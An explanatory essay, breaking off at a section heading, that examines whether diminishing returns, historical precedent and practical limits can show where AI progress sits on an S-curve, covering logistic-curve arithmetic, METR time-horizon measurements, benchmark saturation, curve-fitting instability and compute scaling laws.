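# Can Diminishing Returns, Historical Precedent and Practical Limits Show Where AI Progress Sits on an S-Curve?

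## What an S-curve is and what the three tests are meant to show

An S-curve is a pattern of growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows until it levels off. Its standard mathematical form is the logistic curve. The total number of cases in an epidemic roughly follows this path. Cases multiply while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and the total levels off once few people are left to infect. Engineers and economists draw similar curves for technologies. The pattern matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a widely watched measure of what AI systems can do has grown exponentially since 2019. The lower part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so people who agree on the data can still disagree about whether growth is about to slow.

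People in that disagreement often use three informal tests. They ask whether each gain takes more resources than the last, whether similar predictions came true before, and whether something, such as a shortage of training data, limits how capable AI models can become. How much the tests can show depends partly on which curve they mean.

### The logistic curve

The formula is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

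Here h(t) is the level at time t, and K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs. The inflection point t0 is when growth starts to slow, which on a logistic curve happens at exactly half the ceiling.

Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than 1 that the formula reduces to h ≈ K e^(r(t - t0)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. Long after t0, the exponential term is close to zero and h is just under K. At any moment, the percentage growth rate equals r(1 - h/K), so a quantity grows at 99% of its full rate when it is at 1% of its ceiling, and at 10% of that rate when it is at 90% of its ceiling.

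Take a ceiling of 1,000 and an initial doubling time of one year:

| Years from the inflection point | Level | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| -10 | 0.98 | 2.00 |
| -5 | 30 | 1.97 |
| -3 | 111 | 1.89 |
| -1 | 333 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 500 | 1.50 |
| +1 | 667 | 1.33 |
| +3 | 889 | 1.11 |
| +5 | 970 | 1.03 |

Percentage growth falls from the beginning, but for years it falls too little for anyone to notice. Five years before the inflection point, the level still nearly doubles annually. This slow early decline also makes it hard to estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to early data. But absolute gains are largest around the inflection point, at about 167 in the year before it and again in the year after, so progress looks most impressive when about half the climb is over.

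### Early, late and absent

Hardly anyone disputes that growth must stop somewhere. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, agrees but objects that this doesn't tell us when. The dispute is about where the ceiling lies relative to AI's current abilities and the abilities people care about.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, and we want to know whether it will ever complete tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a working year. On the late reading, the ceiling is near, perhaps at 25 hours, so AI has covered 80% of the distance to the ceiling and progress is about to fade. On the early reading, the ceiling is far off, perhaps at 1,000 hours. AI has covered 2% of the distance and has several doublings left, but progress will flatten before it reaches year-long tasks. On the absent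 reading, AI passes 2,000 hours without slowing, though there may be a ceiling at a million hours, or growth may later stop for some reason nobody has thought of.

The absent reading is less unusual than it sounds. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) describes technical performance as usually growing exponentially with time, at rates that vary greatly between fields. The early and absent readings give the same forecast for the next few years, so evidence against an imminent plateau does little to distinguish between them.

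### What goes on the axes

In *Technology Dynamics*, Murray (2008) warned that the technology S-curve is "not a magic forecasting tool". She taught it to management students at MIT as a prompt for questions, including "what performance measure should I plot?" That question matters for AI because the choice of measure can produce an S-curve by itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score their models. No model can score above 100%, so scores on any benchmark that models learn to solve must flatten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models the score as a logistic function of α(C - D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's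 tasks vary in difficulty. The paper estimates that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 4 (a value chosen here for easy arithmetic), that steady gain takes the score from 10% to 50% in one year and to 90% in the next. The year after adds only about 9 points, even though capability grows just as fast, because few questions are left to get right.

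Two measures avoid this arithmetic limit. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times people on software tasks, runs each AI on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which its success rate is 50%. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI works. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, say the time horizon was invented because accuracy scores have a maximum and so cannot show whether growth is exponential, while a time horizon can rise without limit. In practice, the supply of test tasks limits what can be measured, and METR marks measurements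 above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of AI ability that Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. A model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it has no maximum. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the same progress would appear as a straight line on the index, rising 10 points a year, and as an exponential curve on the time horizon, quadrupling every year. This difference in shape comes from the choice of scale and is not evidence about where the ceiling is.

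Even on a measure with no upper limit, equal steps can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in how difficult they are for an AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty might also rise unevenly with length among longer tasks. If it rose unusually fast somewhere above today's range, the time horizon would grow more slowly even if ability kept improving steadily, and people could easily mistake the slowdown for a ceiling.

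Measures of AI progress have already given different answers about whether it is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four of them. Progress had sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, which suggests no acceleration. That result is weak because only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models. But the three measures that showed acceleration depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

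The choice of horizontal axis also affects the curve's shape. Murray used Clayton Christensen's study of disk drives, in which storage density rose by a steady 34% a year from 1970 to 1989. The same improvement sped up when measured against engineering effort instead of time.

In AI the usual stand-in for effort is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple relation between the two axes:

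growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

The constant c covers both the direct effect of larger training runs and the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If the time horizon doubles every seven months and the growth rate of compute then halves, the doubling time stretches to fourteen months. Progress slows sharply when plotted by year, but it stays on the same straight line when plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic. The relation assumes that compute, rather than the labour of researchers or AI systems, limits the discovery of better algorithms, so it fails if AI systems can do enough of the research themselves.

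The spread of AI among users follows another curve. The share of people who use a technology cannot pass 100%, so adoption must flatten even if the technology keeps improving. Adoption can also keep growing for years after engineers have run out of ways to improve a product. A stall in a chatbot's subscriber numbers is therefore poor evidence that AI models have stopped improving.

### The three tests as arguments

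People rarely write the tests out in full. The diminishing-returns test, as an argument for the late reading, goes like this:

1. Near its ceiling, a technology yields less and less for each unit of effort.
2. Each gain in AI now costs more than the last.
3. So AI is near its ceiling.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for ever-larger models. It also acknowledged that shrinking gains might still justify their cost, and that a small improvement might give a model a valuable or dangerous ability. So even if the conclusion is right, the remaining progress could still be important.

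The historical-precedent test appeals to cases:

1. Earlier technologies attracted confident forecasts of rapid progress, and then stalled.
2. Today's AI resembles them and attracts the same forecasts.
3. So today's AI will probably stall too.

Self-driving cars are one such case. Another is AI's own past, which Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* describes as a cycle in which excitement draws investment, investment drives progress until the existing technology reaches its limits, and disappointment then cuts off the money and produces an "AI winter". Precedent can equally be a reason to distrust forecasts of a plateau. Astral Codex Ten points to official forecasts that repeatedly predicted the growth of solar power would level off, while solar power kept growing.

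The practical-limits test looks for a cause:

1. AI progress depends on something that cannot grow beyond a certain level.
2. AI is close to that level.
3. So AI progress will soon flatten.

Murray's older examples of such limits include the power of the wind for sailing ships and the transmission capacity of copper wire. Limits can also be economic. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h partly because ramjets reached their limit and partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for a possible successor.

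These arguments have different weaknesses. The practical-limits argument is valid, so its conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it is hard to show that AI is close to the limit. The precedent argument is only as strong as the resemblance between AI and the earlier technologies. The diminishing-returns argument has a logical gap, because even if costs rise near a ceiling, they may also rise far from one. Rising costs can still be evidence that AI is late on the curve, but we would need to judge how strong that evidence is.

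### When a signal is informative

Richards Heuer addressed this problem in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book for CIA analysts. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause a high temperature. Heuer recommends asking how probable each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Evidence that is about equally probable under all the hypotheses cannot help to choose between them, however well it fits the favoured one.

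Philosophers of science call a formal version of this the law of likelihood, which *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) credits to Ian Hacking. Data support one hypothesis over another when the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second, exceeds 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

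Suppose some signal, such as a rise in the cost of each gain, would appear with probability 0.8 if AI were early on its curve and 0.9 if it were late. For someone who starts with even odds, seeing the signal multiplies the odds that AI is late by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.8 or 1.125, which raises the probability from 50% to 53%. The change is small because the signal is almost as likely if AI is early. If the signal had only a 0.1 probability of appearing early on the curve, seeing it would raise the probability that AI is late to 90%.

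This person would have learned more from not seeing the signal. Its absence has probability 0.2 under the early reading and 0.1 under the late one, so it would halve the odds of the late reading and lower its probability to 33%. It is also hard to make up for a weak signal by collecting more of them. Moving even odds past 90% would take 19 independent signals of this strength, and reports of rising costs from several companies that train similar models in similar ways are not independent.

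For AI, these probabilities are judgements, and people who hold different readings will often disagree about them. Even without numbers, the standard can show that some evidence doesn't help. The claim that AI must eventually meet some limit is true on the early and late readings and compatible with the absent one, so it favours none of them. A measured limit just above AI's present level would favour the late reading, because such a limit is much more likely to be found if that reading is true.

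## Why fitting a curve to the data does not settle the position

Fitting a logistic curve to the measurements doesn't give a reliable estimate of the ceiling, K, while AI is far below it. At that stage a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential, and the measurements are too rough to tell the two apart. This is why informal tests are needed, even though fitting a curve would be more direct.

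### How far a logistic curve falls below an exponential

Write x for e^(r(t - t0)), the part of the formula that grows exponentially. The logistic curve is then h = Kx / (1 + x), and the exponential that it follows early on is E = Kx. Dividing the first by the second gives h/E = 1/(1 + x), so the logistic curve falls below its matching exponential by the fraction

1 - h/E = x / (1 + x) = h/K

The curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling that the technology has already reached. It is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling.

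Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 16 hours. If the S-curve's ceiling is 160 hours, about a month of work, an exponential with the same early growth would now be at 17.8 hours, and the shortfall is 10%. If the ceiling is 16,000 hours, about eight years of work, the shortfall is 0.1%, or one minute. To tell these two cases apart, we would have to detect a gap of less than two hours. METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

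Measuring more models would reduce the uncertainty, but forecasters still wouldn't know the matching exponential in advance. They have to estimate it from the same measurements, so their estimate grows more slowly than the true exponential and hides most of the shortfall. For example, if five perfectly measured models were released one doubling time apart, and their horizons climbed from 1.1 hours to 16 hours along a logistic curve with a 160-hour ceiling, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those horizons would pass within 2% of every one. The only trace of the ceiling would be a fitted doubling time about 3.5% too long, which nobody would notice without knowing the true one.

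The shortfall eventually becomes obvious. Going from 10% of the ceiling to 50% takes about 3.2 doublings of the matching exponential, which is 13 months if the doubling time is four months. But 50% of the ceiling is the inflection point, so by the time the bend is clear in the data, growth has more or less stopped accelerating.

### Why the fitted ceiling is unstable

A forecaster can still ask a computer for the best-fitting ceiling, and the computer will return one. Three measurements at equal intervals are enough to determine a logistic curve. Suppose the first two horizons are 4 hours and 8 hours, and call the third h3. On a logistic curve, the gap between 1/h and 1/K shrinks by the same factor in every interval, so

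(1/8 - 1/K)² = (1/4 - 1/K)(1/h3 - 1/K)

which simplifies to K = 64 / (16 - h3).

| Third horizon (hours) | Fitted ceiling (hours) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 16 |
| 14 | 32 |
| 15 | 64 |
| 15.5 | 128 |
| 16 | None: growth is exactly exponential |
| Above 16 | None: growth is faster than exponential |

An error of about 6% in the last measurement is enough to change the fitted ceiling from 64 hours to no ceiling. Real fits use more than three points, which helps, but measured horizons are uncertain by much more than 6%.

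METR gives two reasons for not fitting logistic curves to its data. The first is that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The second is that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. The first reason is sound, but it weakens the second. A distant ceiling would leave almost no trace in the data, so the lack of a slowdown is poor evidence against one. METR's exponential describes the past well and is a reasonable guess about the next few doublings, but it can't establish whether AI will get to year-long tasks.

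Debecker and Modis (1994) measured this kind of error in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They generated artificial S-curves, added random noise, fitted logistic curves to the result and compared the fitted ceilings with the true ones. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's full range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. Measurements of the longest time horizons have errors far larger than 10%. The early and late readings also differ on whether the data cover half of the range, so we would need to know roughly where AI progress sits on the curve before we could trust the fit.

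### The fit that put the inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published a logistic fit that seemed to support the late reading. They fitted it to the horizons of 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons, which means exponential growth, with a doubling time of seven months, and reported that the line explained 98% of the variation. METR had also said that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

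They then proposed a second model to explain this, in which the time horizon is the ability of the base model multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models had already begun to level off when reasoning arrived and kept the time horizon growing. They also proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep looking exponential until the last one flattens.

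The paper compares five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and the measured horizons. A lower error means a closer fit.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Squared error in the horizon | 27.37 |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | Likelihood of the models' results on each task | 203.69 |
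| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 339.93 |
| Two-part model, splines (flexible joined-up curves) | Likelihood of the models' results on each task | 511.80 |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | Likelihood of the models' results on each task | 2,874.67 |

The single logistic curve has the lowest error by a wide margin. Taking the square root of the figures in the last column gives it a typical error of about 5 (presumably minutes), compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But much of this advantage arises because, as the middle column shows, it is the only curve whose fitting procedure directly minimised the quantity in the last column.

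Whether errors are measured in logarithms or in minutes matters a great deal when the horizons range from seconds to hours. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for both a model with a 3-minute horizon and one with a 150-minute horizon. The two errors count equally in logarithms, but in squared minutes the first adds 0.09 and the second adds 225. Minimising squared error in minutes therefore fits the newest models closely and largely ignores the first five years. Eight of the 15 models date from September 2024 or later, and those eight largely determine the inflection point. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, which gives it an advantage on the data used to fit it.

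Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison between their curves and METR's unfair, for these reasons. They acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that they have not validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply, and that more than reasoning improved over the period. They say that a plateau and continued exponential growth are both plausible, and that data alone cannot rule out either. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

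That modest conclusion holds up well, but the fitted curve does not. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had put GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection date, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 must have a ceiling below roughly 4.6 hours.

New measurements almost immediately exceeded the ceiling that the logistic curve implied. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Two days later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 was already at about five hours when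 METR measured it in December, but it was not among the 15 models.

METR had changed its tasks, so these figures are not perfectly comparable with the older ones. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 earlier models on the new tasks, the results generally stayed within the old intervals, so the change in tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model landed far from the predicted curve. That criticism is fair for the single logistic curve but a little unfair for the two-part model, which predicted nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026 and a plateau after that. Claude Opus 4.6 came in above both of those forecasts, so its result does not distinguish between them. Later evidence is worse for the two-part model. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human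 Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is still doubling every 3.6 months.

The authors could answer that they predicted a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. There may have been one. But a forecast with that exception is hard to test unless somebody says beforehand what would count as a breakthrough. The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It repeats that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

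Exponential forecasts also did badly over the same months, in the other direction. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought the figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The horizon reported in November was about 40 hours, or one working week. That is less than half of her revised guess and twice what the trend implied, even though the trend had explained 98% of the variation over six years.

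### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A better test is how well each curve predicts models that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest part of each data series and measured how far each curve missed the models released over the following months. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the error over the next six months.

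On the three measures where Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves that bend upwards did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

This avoids the main fault of the comparison by Ge and colleagues, but none of the eight curves Epoch AI considered was an S-curve. The one implying the slowest growth was a straight line for the logarithm of the time horizon, which means steady exponential growth. Only the curves made of two separate lines could have shown a slowdown, and in those the second line was steeper than the first, not flatter.

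Epoch AI did not include an S-curve, and six months is too short to say much about whether one would have won. Starting again from a 16-hour horizon with a doubling time of four months, an exponential reaches 45 hours after six months, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 hours reaches 38. METR could not reliably distinguish the two. A ceiling of 20 or 25 hours would have produced a large and early miss, so the method can detect a ceiling that is very close.

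The acceleration itself is better evidence. Percentage growth on a logistic curve always falls, so rising percentage growth is hard to reconcile with the view that AI progress is late on the curve. The two could still be compatible if something temporarily raised the growth parameter r, which a logistic curve treats as constant. The arrival of reasoning models might have done this, as might AI's own contribution to AI research, which METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic suggests is growing.

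*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of the compute budget. A doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year, so the slower pace had not arrived by November 2026.

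The Epoch Capabilities Index is less clear. It rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first released in June 2024, to GPT-5 in August 2025. By the autumn of 2026 it had risen another 16, to the 166 that Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The smaller second rise could suggest a slowdown, but three scores are far too few to establish one, and the first rise includes the one-off jump that Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared.

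### When the tasks run out

So far we have taken the horizons as given, apart from their wide intervals. The problem that makes those intervals wide gets worse as models improve.

For each measurement, METR fits a logistic curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This curve is easy to confuse with the growth curve. To find the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails.

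Tasks long enough to test the newest models are now scarce. METR (2026) reported in February that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. According to Cotra, when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The human completion times for the longest tasks are also the most likely to be guesses.

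Repeated attempts do not make up for the shortage. METR normally gives a model six attempts at each task, but Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. They calculate that this figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

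Suppose that doubling a task's length lowers a model's chance of success from 50% to 35%, and that every other doubling cuts the odds of success by the same factor. A model with a 50-hour horizon would then pass about 16 of 19 eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 200-hour horizon would pass about 18. Chance could easily erase this two-task difference and hide a fourfold increase in ability.

Faulty tasks can turn the same shortage into an apparent plateau. If two of the 19 tasks have errors that make them impossible, no model can pass more than 17. All sufficiently good models will then get about the same score, and the estimated horizon will stop rising even if models keep improving. Someone who sees only the chart will mistake the test's limit for a limit on AI.

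A related problem occurs at the other end of the curve because METR's formula has only two adjustable parameters, a position and a steepness, so it cannot fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) points out that when a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can become less steep, and the estimated length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time can fall. A forecaster who tracked this 80% horizon could therefore record a decline when the model had improved.

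METR responded to the shortage by finding harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that the new set includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. With the longer tasks, METR could again measure growth that the old set could not.

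The open-ended tasks gave a different result. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. These are real weaknesses, but results from one date don't show where AI is on a curve. We would expect poor results both from an ability that has stalled and from one that has only started to grow. METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to tell which.

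### Errors that bend the curve and errors that only shift it

Only some measurement errors would change the shape of the trend. If METR overestimated every horizon by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance and the shape would stay the same.

Many of the errors seem to be of this harmless kind. A pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at how uncertain the human completion times are. METR treats each time as exact, although it usually averages only the successful attempts of a few people. For 29% of tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a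 factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests one that outsiders cannot check without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, they would have finished faster than a typical expert. The recorded times for the longest tasks would then be too short, the best models' estimated horizons would be too low, and the trend would flatten at the top for reasons unrelated to AI.

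The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, is another example. They estimated each task's difficulty directly from which models passed it, and let difficulty rise with human time along any curve instead of assuming a straight line. To take an exaggerated case, suppose a model's ability improves by one step every six months, and each step doubles the horizon except in the flat stretch, where one step takes it from 2 minutes to 30. The horizon goes from 1 minute to 2 in the first six months, to 30 in the next six, and to 60 in the six after that. A forecaster would see a sharp speed-up and then a sudden slowdown, even though the models had improved at a constant rate.

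In the real data the effect is milder. It changes the estimated horizons of six models from around the time of GPT-4, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend. When they plotted their own estimates of ability, which do not use human times as a scale, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons after rescaling. They are more worried about longer tasks. The relation between length and difficulty is close to a straight line from 30 minutes up to the longest tasks in the data, about 30 hours, but it may not stay straight beyond that. METR's new tasks extend into this longer range.

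Test tasks may also give a misleading picture of ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. The forecast time horizons, inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of this size would be compatible with exponential growth, and would amount to about five doublings, or less than two years at the recent pace. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, progress on real work will follow a different curve from progress on test tasks, perhaps with a closer ceiling, but four months of data from one company cannot establish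 this.

### What epidemic forecasters need to know

Better measurements would help with all of these problems, but they might not be enough. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro and colleagues (2020) studied the same question for a process that scientists understand far better than AI progress. They fitted a standard model of contagion, extended to include lockdowns, to Spain's first wave of COVID-19. Even after new infections had begun to slow, the data still fit a wide range of futures, including some in which the epidemic peaked soon and some in which the lockdown failed to contain it. The forecasts were reliable for a short time and then diverged quickly. The same thing happened when they used artificial data with no errors. They concluded that forecasters can give probabilities for the turning point but not a precise date.

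During the growth phase of a logistic curve, tiny differences in the early data correspond to large differences in where the growth ends. Epidemiologists partly get around this by using information that is not in the case counts, such as how many people are still susceptible, how long patients stay infectious, and how earlier outbreaks of similar diseases went. Astral Codex Ten argues more generally that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it.

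AI has no known equivalent of the number of people left to infect in an epidemic. The three informal tests are attempts to find a substitute. Rising costs might reveal a ceiling before the horizons do, earlier technologies might show how often such growth stalls, and a shortage of data, chips or power might allow an estimate of K that curve fitting cannot provide.

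## The diminishing-returns test: does each gain cost more than the last?

Each cut in an AI model's error takes more compute than the last. But this has been true for as long as researchers have measured it, including the years of fastest progress. This rise in compute would be good evidence that AI is late on its S-curve only if it were faster than before, or if every way of improving the models had become expensive at once.

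### Scaling laws as power laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It predicts a model's error, usually meaning how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, from the resources that went into training it. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which error is proportional to compute raised to a fixed negative exponent:

error = A × C^(-α)

Here C is the training compute, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly error falls. Lohn (2023) explains in *Scaling AI*, a brief for CSET, that developers find such formulas useful because they can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate how good a much larger model would be before they pay for it.

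If α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.891, so error falls by about 11%. The starting amount of compute cancels out, so the percentage is the same whether the developer starts with a small model or a huge one.

| Compute (multiple of the first model) | Error | Error removed by this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
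| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.562 | 0.069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.061 |

Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the benefit of one more unit by a factor of about 11.

These returns look equally bad in every row of the table. A power law has no inflection point and is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so knowing only that the latest gain took more resources than the one before doesn't show whether you are looking at the second row or the last. The likelihood ratio for this signal is therefore 1.

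Error can still fall at a steady rate over time, because developers have multiplied their budgets instead of increasing them by fixed amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year.

The exponent depends on what researchers fit. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute under the law fitted for Chinchilla, a Google model. That implies an exponent of about 0.15, or a 30% cut in error for each tenfold increase in compute. The 30% figure looks much better than 11% partly because it leaves out the error that no model could remove, since some text is impossible to predict. That unavoidable error limits how well a model can predict text, but we can't infer from it how long a task the model could complete.

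### Three claims that share a name

People use "diminishing returns" for three different claims. One is that each gain requires more resources than the last, which is what a power law describes. Another is that gains have fallen below what the fitted power law predicted. The third is that future gains will be too small to matter to anyone who uses the models.

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued on the blog Econlib that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data. Someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks, Sumner wrote, would not know ten times as much after reading a hundred. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that this was correct but that everyone in the field should already have known it, since researchers had measured the effect in detail and designed their models around it. "The returns have always diminished, right from the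 start," Gwern wrote. Gwern would consider it news only if results were worse than the known power laws predict, and *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on Gwern's site, says this is what "diminishing returns" really means.

Gwern is right that a shortfall from the scaling law's prediction is much better evidence of a ceiling than rising costs are. We would expect a shortfall if AI were near a ceiling, but Gwern lists several other possible causes. The training run might have gone wrong. The model might predict text as well as expected without getting better at useful tasks, or get better at benchmarks without users noticing. Or the model might be smaller than people assumed.

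With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts error by 21% and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. An observer who expects a model with a hundred times the compute, but gets one with ten times, will see about half the predicted improvement even if the scaling law holds perfectly. Outsiders can easily misjudge the increase in compute because companies keep the size of their largest models secret.

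A scaling law also describes only one way of building models, and developers can find a better one. Before Chinchilla, they built very large models and trained them on relatively little data. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), compared with more than 500 billion in the largest models of the time, but it was trained on more data and performed better. A confirmed shortfall would therefore show that one method was reaching its limits. To conclude that AI as a whole was late on the S-curve, we would also need a reason to think that no other method was available.

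### When a small cut in error matters

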